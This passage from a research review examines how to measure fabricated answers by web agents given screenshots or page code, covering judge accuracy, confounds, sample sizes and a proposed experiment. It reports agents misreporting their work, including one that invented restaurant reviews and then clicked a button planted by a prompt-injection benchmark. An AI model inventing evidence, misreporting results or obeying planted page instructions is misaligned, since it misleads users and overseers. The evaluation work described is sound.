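The direction in the last column refers to the measure beside it. Higher success does not necessarily mean fewer fabrications, as in the earlier 100-task example.

| Study | Inputs | Model | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeters and colleagues | Tree or tree + screenshot | GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Precision of submitted addresses | Lower with the screenshot in all search groups |
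| Peeters and colleagues | Tree or screenshot | GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Precision of submitted addresses | Lower with the screenshot alone; unfinished runs probably count as zero |
| Guan and colleagues | Tree + screenshot or plain screenshot | Six models | Success | Higher with the tree for five models, lower for GPT-5.4 |
| Ishmam and Marino | HTML, tree, screenshot or set-of-marks | Three small open-weight models | Success | Higher with text |
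| Koh and colleagues | Tree, with or without captions and screenshot | GPT-4, GPT-4V | Success on tasks that need images | Higher with captions, and higher again with screenshots |
| *EntWorld* | Tree, screenshot or both | Several models | Success | Highest with both, lowest with the screenshot |
| *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* | Tree or tree + screenshot | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success | No clear difference |
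| *DECEPTICON* | Tree or set-of-marks screenshot | One agent | Success, and how often a page misled the agent | Both higher with the screenshot |
| Wang and colleagues | Page text, with or without vision on poor pages | Qwen3-Coder-Plus, with Qwen3-VL-Plus added for vision | Answers labelled as hallucinated | Lower with vision and a counter; no figures given |
| Gupta and colleagues | Tree or screenshot | Gemini 3 Flash or MolmoWeb-8B | Success | Higher with the tree, but the model also differs |

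## Why current measurements do not settle the question

Researchers could count fabrications directly instead of inferring them from success rates. But a fabricated answer usually looks like any other, so someone has to compare it with what the agent saw, and every way of doing that introduces errors.

### Exact matches and human reviewers

The simplest check, a program that compares the agent's answer with a stored one, rejects many good answers. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs from five web-agent benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts called successful. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that named the park in a full sentence.

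For counting fabrications, exact matching has a bigger flaw: a lucky guess passes, while misreadings and inventions fail in the same way.

Human reviewers can check the evidence, but they also miss fabrications. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), pairs of reviewers agreed in about 80% of runs on whether an agent had succeeded. After seeing an AI judge's verdict and reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure. In one run, an agent had listed the services at a UPS pickup point. A reviewer gave the agent credit because the services sounded normal for UPS, then realised that no screenshot showed them. Reviewers and models often share background knowledge, so a model's fabrications may seem plausible to reviewers.

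### How accurate AI judges are

Most large studies use a model as the judge because human review is slow. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges, and none reached 70% precision, so over 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed.

Those judges used models from 2024 and 2025. Rosset and colleagues later built the Universal Verifier, which writes a checklist for the task before it sees the run and picks out the most relevant screenshots for each item. It scores the checklist once from the agent's text alone and again with screenshots, and treats differences between the two scores as possible hallucinations. The table compares it with two older judges. In each cell, the first figure covers 140 runs that in-house experts labelled, and the second covers 106 runs that outside reviewers labelled:

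| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. However, this comparison uses the labels that outside reviewers gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. Its agreement with their original labels was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 between two reviewers. The reviewers changed some labels because the verifier had found real errors they had missed,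 but they may have changed others out of deference to it.

These figures also concern success, and a judge that recognises success well may be worse at recognising fabrication. In the phone-agent study by Jin and colleagues, hallucination rates depended on the judge. The best judge, Gemini-3, named an error type that experts had also marked in 81% of test cases, and another model, Seed-1.8, did so in 69%. GUI-Owl-7B's hallucination rate was 13 points higher than UI-TARS-1.5-7B's when Gemini-3 was the judge, but the two rates were within half a point of each other when Seed-1.8 was.

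### When the judge sees less than the agent

A judge can also be biased towards one kind of input. Rosset and colleagues define fabrication as a claim with no basis in the evidence, such as a price that appears in none of the screenshots. Checking claims against screenshots works for a screenshot agent, but a page-code agent can read the coffee grinder's warranty terms from the code without scrolling to them, so no screenshot shows them. A judge that has only the screenshots would classify an accurate report of the terms as fabricated.

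A judge that has only text would make the opposite error and call the delivery date in the banner image invented. This is a risk in Wang and colleagues' study of V-GEMS, where the judge probably received no images.

A judge can also overlook errors when its input is incomplete. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one. The judge had no screenshot and accepted the agent's description.

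A simple formula shows how much this could distort a comparison. Let *F* be the true share of answers that contain a fabrication, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *a* the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

*s* × *F* + *a* × (1 − *F*).

Suppose that a screenshot agent and a page-code agent both fabricate 10% of their answers, and that a judge who sees only screenshots catches 80% of each agent's fabrications. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the screenshot agent's honest answers and 8% of the page-code agent's, because some of the page-code agent's answers rely on text that never appeared on screen. The measured fabrication rates are then 9.8% and 15.2%, so the page-code agent appears to fabricate about 55% more often even though the true rates are equal. Running more tasks would not correct this error and would make the false difference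 look more certain.

Giving the judge both inputs is a necessary remedy but may not be enough. Lù and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, showing it different views of the page on which the agent finished:

| What the judge saw of the final page | Precision | Share of successful runs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
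| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge's precision was almost as high without screenshots or page code as with both, which suggests that it relied heavily on the agent's own account. Newer models may use the evidence better, but researchers would have to check this for each kind of agent they compare.

### What else changes with the input

Even a perfect judge of fabrication could not show that input caused the difference between two agents if they also differ in other ways. Screenshot and page-code agents usually use different action formats, which alone can change how often they reach the right page. Missed clicks raise the share of tasks with fabricated answers if the agent answers without the evidence, but lower it if the agent runs out of steps and gives no answer.

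*DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work on a desktop computer, gives agents the same actions whether they receive a screenshot alone or a screenshot with the tree. This removes one difference between the two conditions, but a shared set of actions can still favour one input. For example, agents that have to click by coordinates cannot use the tree's element references to click.

How much of the page each agent receives also matters. An agent that receives the text of the whole page does not need to scroll, which should lower its fabrication rate. But some page-code agents receive much less. In the study of false completion by Yin and colleagues, the software kept only the elements of the tree that were visible and clickable. A paragraph of warranty terms is usually not clickable, so an agent with this input might never receive it and would have more opportunity to invent an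 answer.

Yin and colleagues also limited the page-text agent's input to 26,000 tokens. When a session grew longer, the software replaced the oldest steps with a short summary of facts. If a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens and a tree 6,700, then 26,000 tokens hold 17 screenshots but only three trees. With equal limits, a page-code agent therefore loses earlier pages sooner and has to rely on notes or summaries, which could raise its rate of unsupported answers.

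Training can bias a comparison of screenshots and page code in either direction. For tasks on live websites, Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5 only on runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the Universal Verifier's checklist. That should discourage claims that the screenshots don't support. Fara-1.5 would probably make more errors of every kind, including fabrications, if it were given page text instead, because the input would be unfamiliar. The test would then make screenshots look better than they are for a model trained on both. A model trained mainly on page text would bias the comparison the other way.

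Differences between models can be larger than any of these effects. Rosset and colleagues counted 0.82 hallucinations per WebVoyager run for Fara-7B, a small screenshot agent, and 0.42 for GPT-5 with numbered boxes, but these agents differ in both model and input. *RADAR* (2026), a study of how well agents can use websites, combines three models in its visual results and four in its page-code results, because DeepSeek's interface did not accept images. If three models fabricated answers on 10% of tasks with either input, and a fourth, text-only model did so on 30%, the average would be 10% for screenshots and 15% for page code, even though the input made no difference to the three models that used both.

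### How many tasks a comparison needs

A difference between 15% and 10% would matter to users, but most web-agent benchmarks are too small to detect it reliably. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. For two separate samples with true rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of tasks each agent needs is approximately

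*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

For rates of 15% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 682. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so each agent needs roughly 685 tasks. If the rates refer to answered tasks, an agent that answers 60% of the time needs about 1,140 tasks to produce enough answers. With WebMall's 91 tasks per agent, a comparison would reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 26%, by the same calculation.

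Running both agents on the same tasks can reduce these numbers. If both fabricate on a task, or neither does, the task says nothing about which is worse. Only tasks on which exactly one of them fabricates count, and there are fewer of those when the agents tend to fail on the same tasks. All three rows below assume overall rates of 15% and 10%:

| Both agents fabricate | Only the screenshot agent | Only the page-code agent | Tasks needed |
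|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of tasks (failures unrelated) | 13.5% | 8.5% | about 690 |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 8% | 7% | 2% | about 280 |

In tests of single controls by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5.4's success rate was 6.8 percentage points higher with plain screenshots than with numbered boxes. Because both settings used the same 2,910 tasks, the margin of error was 1.5 points, instead of the roughly 2 points it would have been with two separate samples of that size.

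*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests whether instructions planted in a page can divert an agent from its task. Its only published input comparison is far smaller. To justify using only the accessibility tree, the paper compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the calendar site with the tree alone (12.5%) and with both inputs (8.6%), in about 105 runs each. If the choice of input made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time.

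That result does not show that the inputs are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of adding screenshots to about 12 points against. At the unfavourable end, screenshots would have eliminated nearly all of the agent's successes. A study would need about 960 runs per input to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.9 points. It would need about 620 per input to have the same chance of showing that two rates near 10% differ by less than 5 points.

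The 105 runs are also not fully independent, because the benchmark pairs only three calendar tasks with 35 planted messages each. If the agent can't handle one of the tasks, about a third of its runs will fail for the same reason.

The comparison measured success and hijacking, not fabrication. In another run from the same benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B invented ten restaurant reviews, with details about cold pizza, and reported them to the user. It then clicked the planted button. The benchmark's attack score records the click but not the invented reviews.

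### An experiment that could answer the question

An adequate experiment would use one model that can handle both inputs well, and would vary the input and the action format separately:

| Input | Agent acts by coordinates | Agent acts by element reference |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Plain screenshot | Screenshot with numbered boxes |
| Page text | Text with each element's position | Text with each element's reference |
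| Both | Screenshot and text with positions | Numbered screenshot and text with references |

The numbered boxes don't add any of the page's text, so the agent still has to read it from the image. The software should capture the code and the screenshot at the same moment, limit the text to what the screenshot shows, and give every agent the same number of earlier pages. Testing agents with whole-page text as well would then show how much of any advantage comes from seeing more of the page.

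The tasks need answerable and unanswerable versions. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for this, with 855 tasks about blocked web pages. In its simulated environment, each request comes in three versions. In the first, the page is accessible. In the second, the page is blocked but the agent can find a legitimate alternative, such as an archived copy. In the third, only misleading lookalikes are available, and the agent succeeds only if it gives no answer and correctly explains what blocked it.

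Liu and colleagues also put a different answer in each possible source, so they can tell from the agent's answer which source it used. Researchers studying fabrication could do the same with values that a model is unlikely to guess. The coffee grinder's page might give a warranty of 31 months, while a similar grinder's page gives 17. An agent that reports 17 for the first grinder has misattributed a real value. If the researchers remove the warranty from every page and the agent reports "24 months", it has fabricated the answer, and a program can detect this without an AI judge.

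The instructions should allow the agent to say that it found nothing, and the scoring needs a rule for conflicting evidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should refrain from acting, counts a clear report of the conflict as an abstention on information tasks. It does not count silently choosing one source. By that rule, a hybrid agent should get credit for reporting that the screen shows $189 and the code shows $219.

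A judge is still necessary for answers in free text. It should check for fabrication against the exact screenshots and page text that the agent received, and check whether the claim is true against a full record of the page in both forms. People should check a sample of its decisions from every setting, because a judge that is accurate on average may be biased against one kind of agent.

Running 700 answerable and 700 unanswerable tasks in each of the six settings would take 8,400 runs. That is feasible. Guan and colleagues used nearly 70,000 runs to compare six models, although their tasks were much shorter.

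### Studies from late 2026 that come close

Guan and colleagues' August study comes closest in size and control, but it never tests page text alone and includes no tasks that require factual answers. Its tree and plain-screenshot conditions also differ in action format as well as input. Yin and colleagues' September study includes both page-text and screenshot agents and examines false claims of completion, but it runs the two kinds of agent on different software.

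*AgentHeal*, from October, has the most suitable tasks. Average success fell from 89.4% when pages were accessible to 43.7% when they were blocked, so agents often had to choose between abstaining and making something up. However, it examines how well agents recover, how reliable they are and how many steps they take, not which input they should receive. *OS-Omni* (2026), a November benchmark of long tasks on computers and phones, can give agents screenshots, accessibility trees or both, but its main results use only screenshots. Running *AgentHeal*'s tasks with those three inputs would be a practical first version of the experiment, and 855 tasks would be enough to detect a difference between 15% and 10% across the whole set.
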